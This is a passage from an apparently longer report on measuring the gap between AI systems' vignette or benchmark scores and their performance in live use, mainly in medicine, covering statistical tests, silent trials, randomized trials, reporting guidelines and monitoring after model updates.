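A backtest normally assumes that the strategy's trades would not have changed past prices. That is reasonable for someone investing $10,000 in large companies, but not for a fund that wants to buy a tenth of a small company. Similarly, a live test with $10,000 can't show what would happen if a million people used the same model to invest their savings.

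A lender's profit from a model can also depend on whether its rivals use it. If only one bank has a model that identifies reliable borrowers whom others overlook, the bank can lend to them at a good profit. Once its rivals use the same model, those borrowers will have several offers, and the bank may have to cut its interest rate or accept riskier customers. The bank could then earn less from the model even if it predicted default as well as before.

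The economy also changes for reasons unrelated to any model. During 2022, the year of Bowen's applications, the typical rate on a 30-year American mortgage rose from just over 3% to about 7%. The prompt included only the year, so an interest rate that was sensible for January would have been far too low by October. Bowen and colleagues followed the loans for about two years, during which American unemployment stayed low. A model that ranked borrowers correctly in those years might still do so in a recession, but a bank that used those years to estimate how many would default could set aside far too little money for losses.

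## How an evaluator can find and measure the gap

Tests that cost far less than a randomized trial can reveal most of the ways a vignette score can mislead. The table lists the least expensive test likely to reveal each one.

| What vignettes can miss | Cheapest test that reveals it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Turn real records into vignettes and run the system on both versions | The system does worse on the record than on the vignette of the same case |
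| Altered case mix | Sort a few hundred live cases by type and reweight the vignette scores | The reweighted score differs from the original |
| Format effects | Vary the wording and the answer format separately | The score changes although the facts do not |
| Users' omissions | Have people describe the case to the system in their own words | Important facts never reach the system |
| Unused advice | Show people the system's answer to the full case and record what they decide | They decide against correct advice |
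| Unchanged outcomes | Randomize access to the system and follow what happens | People fare no better with the system than without it |
| Change over time | Rerun the old test and a fresh sample of live cases at intervals | The score falls on either |

### Writing down the assumptions

A test score predicts errors in live use only under further assumptions, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls generalization conditions. Raman and colleagues want test designers to publish their assumptions on a BenchmarkCard, a short form that accompanies the test. The designer states what the test is for, who wrote the cases, and whether each case contains everything needed to answer it. The designer also states whether the system receives one message or several, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the test measures. Anyone considering the system then notes beside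 each entry whether it holds in their own setting.

Raman and colleagues filled in a card that covers five assumptions behind the scenarios Bean and colleagues used. The assumption about who writes the input fails, because experienced physicians wrote the scenarios but patients write their own messages. The assumption of complete information holds only partially, because patients forget or misreport things. The other three assumptions (a single message, no human decision-maker, and accuracy as the outcome) also fail.

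A bank could fill in a similar card for a credit model in an afternoon, and might find, before running the model, that the test measures an outcome other than repayment.

Staged evaluation, as Raman and colleagues call it, starts with the card. The evaluator first collects live data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of real messages, and measures how far performance drops when each assumption fails. If the drop is large, the team improves the model and tests again. The evaluator then uses expert judgement and earlier studies to rank the outcome assumptions by importance, and runs experiments on the most important ones. A team can also change the deployment to make an assumption true, for example by adding reminders so that users act on correct advice more often.

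Raman and colleagues say that a system can be deployed safely once the remaining drop is small enough that performance in the test and in use should be about equal. But a system can also have no gap because it does equally badly in both settings. Evaluators also can't test an assumption that nobody has listed. The Toronto team whose kidney model failed on PNG images is unlikely to have thought to write "all images are JPEGs" on a card. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether the cards improve deployment.

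### Can a classifier tell vignettes from live queries?

A classifier can find differences that nobody thought to list. The method comes from Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). Suppose an evaluator has 500 vignettes and 500 live queries. The evaluator labels each text by its source, shuffles the texts and sets 200 aside. The evaluator then trains a classifier on the other 800 to tell the two sources apart, and has it guess the source of each of the 200.

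If the vignettes and live queries were alike, it would be right about half the time. With 200 guesses, chance alone would take its accuracy above

$$0.5 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{200}} \approx 0.56$$

only about one time in 20. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be strong evidence of a difference. Different versions of the same vignette should all go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the classifier can succeed by recognising a case it has already seen.

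High classifier accuracy doesn't show that the difference matters. The classifier may be relying on the fact that doctors use full stops and patients often don't, which may not affect the quality of the advice. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) points out that the classifier's confidence in each guess helps to show where two samples differ. An evaluator could read the live queries that the classifier identified most confidently and look for what they have in common. The evaluator could also compare the system's scores on the most and least lifelike vignettes. If those scores are similar, and the cases are about equally hard, the difference in style may be harmless.

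The samples can differ even when the classifier's accuracy is near 50%. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron, 2016) reports that, in simulations, classifier accuracy missed real differences more often than statistical tests designed to find them.

The choice of live queries also affects what a comparison can show. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations, compares its simulated patients' messages with those of real users. The real messages come from 50 voice conversations with one AI system, Amanda. People may type differently from how they speak, so a close match would be limited evidence that the simulated messages resemble those sent to a text chatbot.

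### One case, two versions

An evaluator can measure how much the vignette format itself helps a system by writing vignettes from real records and running the system on both versions of each case. Both versions describe the same patient, so differences between patients can't explain a difference in the scores. Rousseau and colleagues did something similar with obstetricians, turning patients' files into written cases.

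Suppose a hospital does this with 100 patients:

| | Right on the record | Wrong on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the vignette | 60 | 22 |
| Wrong on the vignette | 6 | 12 |

The system scores 82% on the vignettes and 66% on the records. Only the 28 patients in the top right and bottom left cells provide evidence about which version is harder. If the versions were equally hard, those patients should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

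The evaluator can then look for the cause by testing intermediate versions of the case. One version might keep the vignette's wording but add back the irrelevant test results, and another might remove the facts the doctor never wrote down. All versions must have the same answer key, and none can mention the diagnosis.

Test cases built from real records still need this comparison. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) compares eight strategies for reasoning about a patient's history, using 385 dialogues that a language model wrote from hospital data in MIMIC-IV. The paper states that the ranking has not been shown to hold for real notes and conversations. Real notes are more ambiguous and repetitive, and have more gaps. Running the strategies on the original notes for even 50 of the patients would give a first indication of whether the ranking holds.

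### Changing the wording but not the facts

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) shows how hard it is to change only the wording of a case. The researchers took 1,000 vignettes from US medical licensing questions and had a language model retell each one in three voices: one clinical, one that described the illness in terms of money worries and work, and one that used family, tradition and bodily metaphors. A second model checked that each retelling kept every original fact, and the researchers regenerated those that failed.

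This check catches omissions but not additions. The original vignettes averaged 137 words, while the retellings about money averaged 261 and those about family averaged 301. One AI judge found at least one relevant addition in 86% of the money retellings and 79% of the family ones, compared with 23% of the clinical retellings. Only about half of the money and family retellings gave the patient's age as a number. If a model does worse on these versions, the cause could be the voice, the extra length, the added facts or the vaguer age. To isolate the effect of the voice, an evaluator should match the versions for length and have a clinician check for additions as well as omissions.

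The answer format needs its own comparison. The simplest design, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, tests every case in both the original and the patient's wording, with a letter answer and a free-text answer for each. If they had compared only the original prompt with a patient's message answered in prose, they would have seen accuracy fall by 3 points without knowing whether the wording or the format caused it.

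Free-text answers also need a judge, and the judge's errors can be mistaken for the system's. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two AI judges, which disagreed on 11.5% of the prose answers to patient-style messages. It is worth having a clinician label some answers without seeing the judges' labels, and reporting how often the clinician and the judges disagree.

### Reweighting to the live case mix

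If a test contains too many of some cases and too few of others, the evaluator can correct the average. Let $r_k$ be the system's score on cases of type $k$ and $w_k$ the share of live cases of that type. The expected score in use is

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

The table illustrates how much this can matter. It compares the health benchmarks that Rajkomar and colleagues classified with US office visits, which stand in for live use. The scores in the last column are invented.

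| Type of case | Share of benchmark queries | Share of office visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% | 70% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% | 90% |
| New or acute symptoms | 24.2% | 24% | 80% |
| Everything else | 67.6% | 14% | 92% |

With the benchmark's mix, the system scores 87.8%. With the mix of office visits, it scores 80.1%.

The corrected score is also less certain. If the benchmark had 1,000 queries, only 55 would be about chronic conditions, but they would determine 39% of the corrected score. The margin of error would grow from about 2 points either way to about 5.5. An evaluator who expects to reweight should therefore write extra cases of the types common in use.

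Reweighting cannot help with a type of case missing from the test, because the formula has no $r_k$ for it. Rajkomar and colleagues found 39 queries about malaria and 25 about tuberculosis among 18,707. The newest group of benchmarks, which includes simulated chatbot conversations, had nine queries about suicidal thoughts and five about self-harm. A smaller test with the same mix could easily contain none of these.

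The evaluator can still work out how much the missing cases could change the score. Suppose a tenth of a clinic's patients have suspected malaria, the test has no malaria cases, and the system scores 85% on everything else. Its score in use could be anywhere from 76.5%, if it gets every malaria case wrong, to 86.5%, if it gets them all right.

The formula also doesn't correct for the spectrum effect. If the test's diabetes cases are textbook examples and the clinic's diabetes patients also have three other illnesses, the corrected score will still be too high.

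### Testing with users

If users leave facts out of their messages, the remedy is probably a better interview. If they don't act on good advice, it is probably a clearer answer. An evaluator therefore needs to know which problem is larger. Three randomly assigned groups can show this. One group discusses the case with the system, another sees the system's answer to the full written case, and a control group uses whatever it would normally use. Suppose these are the results:

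| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| System alone, with the full case | 90% |
| People shown the system's answer to the full case | 70% |
| People who discuss the case with the system | 45% |
| Control group | 50% |

Even when the advice is based on full information, people's decisions score 20 points lower than the system's answers. The gap grows by another 25 points when people have to describe the case themselves. The system does not help these people, since the control group does at least as well.

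Such an experiment is fairly inexpensive, since detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 385 people per group. The participants should be the people who will use the system, such as triage nurses for a triage tool. The experiment should also run for more than one session, because people can pay less attention to advice over time, as Virginia's judges did.

With written cases, an evaluator can deliberately include wrong advice to see how often people follow it, which would be unethical with real patients. The share of wrong advice should match the system's error rate on real records, or the experiment will misjudge the harm from over-reliance.

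### Silent running

Silent running can expose faults that nobody listed. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends it for this reason as a stage before live use, along with checks on different groups of patients and tests with deliberately difficult images. Silent running also supplies the live case mix for the reweighting formula.

The silent trial by Kwong and colleagues shows why an evaluator should check more than the AUC. At the alarm level the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney in the first live sample. Even after the team fixed the image format and the AUC recovered, the model correctly cleared only 32% of the kidneys that did not need surgery, compared with 69% in the original test. Doctors would have received far more false alarms than the AUC suggested. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it cleared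 54% of these kidneys in a second silent trial.

Silent running can also set an upper limit on the benefit to expect. Suppose the system and the clinicians disagree about 80 of 1,000 patients. A panel decides that the system was right about 45 of them, the clinicians about 25, and neither about 10. If clinicians always knew when to follow the advice, they would make 45 more correct decisions, an improvement of 4.5 percentage points. If they followed it every time, they would gain 45 correct decisions but lose 25, an improvement of 2 points. If even 4.5 points would not justify the cost, a trial is unnecessary.

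The system might still help in ways this calculation leaves out, such as by prompting a doctor to ask another question. The panel also has to judge the cases without knowing which answer came from the system.

Evaluators have little official guidance on this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials in health care. Lana Tikhomirov, a researcher on that review, called the lack of guidance "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

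### What zero failures can show

A system that makes no dangerous errors in a test may still make them in use. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

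With 60 cases and no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 5%. A system that would harm one patient in 20 could pass such a test by luck. In Boston, no physician had to stop any of AMIE's 100 chats with patients, which is consistent with a true rate of such stops of up to about 3%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 1,000.

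The bound is valid only if the cases are independent. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses to Ramaswamy and colleagues' extra emergencies. If those were 128 independent cases, the bound would be 2.3%. But they were versions of only four emergencies, and if each emergency counts as one case, the exact bound is 53%. Even the 53% bound assumes the researchers picked the four at random from all emergencies, but they chose textbook examples.

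Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a perfect result should shift an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose the evaluator is unsure whether a model produces harmful output 1% or 0.5% of the time. If none of 520 prompts produces harmful output, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

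For rare failures, Kaur therefore recommends tests that separate safe and unsafe systems more sharply, rather than just longer tests. If an unsafe system fails a case nine times in ten and a safe system fails it once in ten, a single pass raises the odds that the system is safe by a factor of nine. Ordinary prompts that the unsafe system fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05% would shift the odds as much only after about 4,400 passes without a failure. However, a hospital rarely knows how often safe and unsafe systems would fail a particular case.

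### Randomizing access

Only a comparison with people who lack the system can show whether it improves outcomes. *AI as an intervention* recommends first trying a cheaper method, off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if decisions had followed the model. Because of selective labels, this method works only if, in similar past cases, people sometimes made the decision the model recommends.

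A randomized trial avoids this problem but may have to be very large. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients and an evaluator wants to detect a fall to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196+0.0148)}{0.005^2} \approx 10{,}800$$

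The Nairobi trial by Agweyu and colleagues had about 4,700 per arm and a failure rate close to 2%, so it was too small to reliably detect an improvement of this size.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator randomizes individual patients. Trials of decision support usually randomize clinicians, because a clinician who sees the advice for one patient may remember it when treating the next. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. With $m$ patients per clinician, the evaluator has to multiply the sample by

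$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the results of one clinician's patients are. In Nairobi, each officer treated about 94 of the trial's patients. If $\rho$ were 0.01, the required sample would almost double, to about 20,800 per arm. If it were 0.001, the sample would grow by only 9%.

More patients can't always make up for too few clinicians. However many patients each clinician sees, the trial never contains more information than

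$$\frac{\text{number of clinicians per arm}}{\rho}$$

independent patients would provide. With 51 clinicians per arm and $\rho = 0.01$, that is 5,100, less than half of what the evaluator needs.

A trial can be much smaller if it measures a more common outcome. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, also a reduction of a quarter, takes about 900 people per arm before allowing for clustering. But common outcomes are often process measures, such as errors in the notes, and the evaluator then needs separate evidence that fewer errors lead to better health. The evaluator can also enrol only high-risk patients, but the result may not hold for other patients.

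An evaluator can run the system silently in the control group, as Penda Health did in its first study, to see how clinicians handle similar cases without the alerts.

### Do higher vignette scores predict better results in use?

All the tests so far measure the gap for one system. No study of a single system can show whether a ranking by vignette scores carries over to live use. Suppose a system scores 90% on vignettes and 75% in use. At least three rules fit:

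| Rule that fits the first system | Prediction for a second system that scores 80% on vignettes |
|---|---|
| The score in use is 15 points lower | 65% |
| The score in use is five sixths of the vignette score | 67% |
| The score in use is 75% whatever the vignette score | 75% |

If the last rule is true, vignettes are useless for choosing between systems. One system cannot rule it out, however large the trial.

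An evaluator therefore has to test several systems in both settings and see whether the rankings agree. With only five systems, the rankings would have to match perfectly for the agreement to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, show how to do this with more systems. They tested 23 language models from six families to see whether scores on well-known tests of common sense predicted scores on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what somebody wrongly believes. A simple correlation could mislead because large models tend to do better at everything, so Gevers and Daelemans also checked whether the scores still predicted anything after accounting for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests. Finally, they fitted their predictions on five families and tried them on the sixth. This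 last step is useful to a hospital, which will want to predict the performance of models that were not in the study.

The common-sense tests consistently predicted performance on only a few of the tasks. Removing or rewording ambiguous questions did not improve the predictions, so doing the same to vignettes may not improve their predictions of live performance. However, the tasks were themselves multiple-choice tests, some with very few questions, so the study is more useful as an example of how to check predictions than as evidence of how well vignettes predict performance in deployment.

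Two vignette tests can agree because they share the same fault, so agreement between them is not enough either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks, points out that few benchmarks, if any, have evidence that they measure what they should.

An evaluator can make a similar comparison with one system at several sites. Suppose the gap at five hospitals is −4, −10, −6, −18 and −7 points. The average is −9, with a 95% confidence interval from about −16 to −2, so the system clearly does worse in use on average. But if the gaps follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital's gap runs from about −26 to +8. That hospital would still need a local test, which McCradden and colleagues also call for.

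### What researchers and companies have to report

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) led work on DECIDE-AI, the main guideline for small live studies in medicine, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped to write. It covers studies in which the system's advice can affect real patients, so it excludes silent running. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. For example, researchers should state the system's intended patients and users, current practice, how the system will fit into care, and its intended effect on patients. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the wording.

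The experts treated users as participants in the study alongside patients, because a user's experience can change how well the system works. They made a comparison group optional, since early studies are usually too small to show a benefit. They allowed a team to change the system during an early study, provided it does so safely and reports the changes. They thought users' trust in the system was important but left it out because there is no agreed way to measure it.

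DECIDE-AI lists what researchers should report but sets no minimum standard for study quality. One item covers how users' performance changed with experience, and a team that did not examine this can meet the item by saying so and explaining why. Vasey and colleagues warn that following the guideline does not indicate a study's quality or replace regulators' requirements.

Large trials have their own guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the results. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, both guidelines add items on the algorithm's version, how input data are handled, how people interact with the system, and how errors are analyzed. Rajkomar and colleagues want something similar for benchmarks, a "query profile" describing the kinds of patients and questions in a test.

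Regulators don't generally require evidence that patients do better. HealthDay reports that only 2.5% of the AI devices authorized in the US were linked to a registered prospective trial. Companies may have given the FDA evidence they never registered or published, which a hospital can't check. According to the orthopaedic guide, before an American hospital runs a system silently, an ethics board has to decide whether it counts as a device, and further oversight follows if it does.

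### When the model or the cases change

A test result applies to the version of the system that the evaluator tested. DECIDE-AI defines a version as the state of all the system's components at one point in time. These components include supporting software and hardware as well as the model.

The cases also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) tests how a model trained on earlier prompts performs on later ones. It uses a million real queries sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, with a separate sample of 1,000 prompts from each month. A hospital could keep monthly samples in the same way, but it would need about 680 cases in each of two months to detect a fall from 90% to 85% between them.

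To separate a change in the model from a change in the cases, an evaluator can run the old and new models on both old and new cases:

| | Last year's cases | This year's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 86% | 80% |
| New model | 90% | 83% |

The new model is better than the old one on both sets, but the cases have become harder, so the result fell from 86% last year to 83% this year. Someone who compared only those two figures would think that the update had made the system worse. The evaluator should run both models on both sets before the switch, because the comparison is impossible once the old model is no longer available.

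After an update, a hospital can repeat the tests of records, wording and answer format within days. Silent running takes longer, and a trial may take a year or more. Anyone who applies the result of the Nairobi trial to a model newer than GPT-4o is assuming that clinicians would respond to the new model's advice in much the same way. A short experiment with users could check that assumption.

Since 2022, American law has allowed device manufacturers to agree with the FDA on a plan for future changes, so that updates within the plan don't need a new application. A hospital that uses a device with such a plan may therefore receive a changed model without a new regulatory decision, so its contract should require the vendor to announce updates before they take effect.

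Monitoring also has to continue after launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Yet *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI systems in clinical use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.
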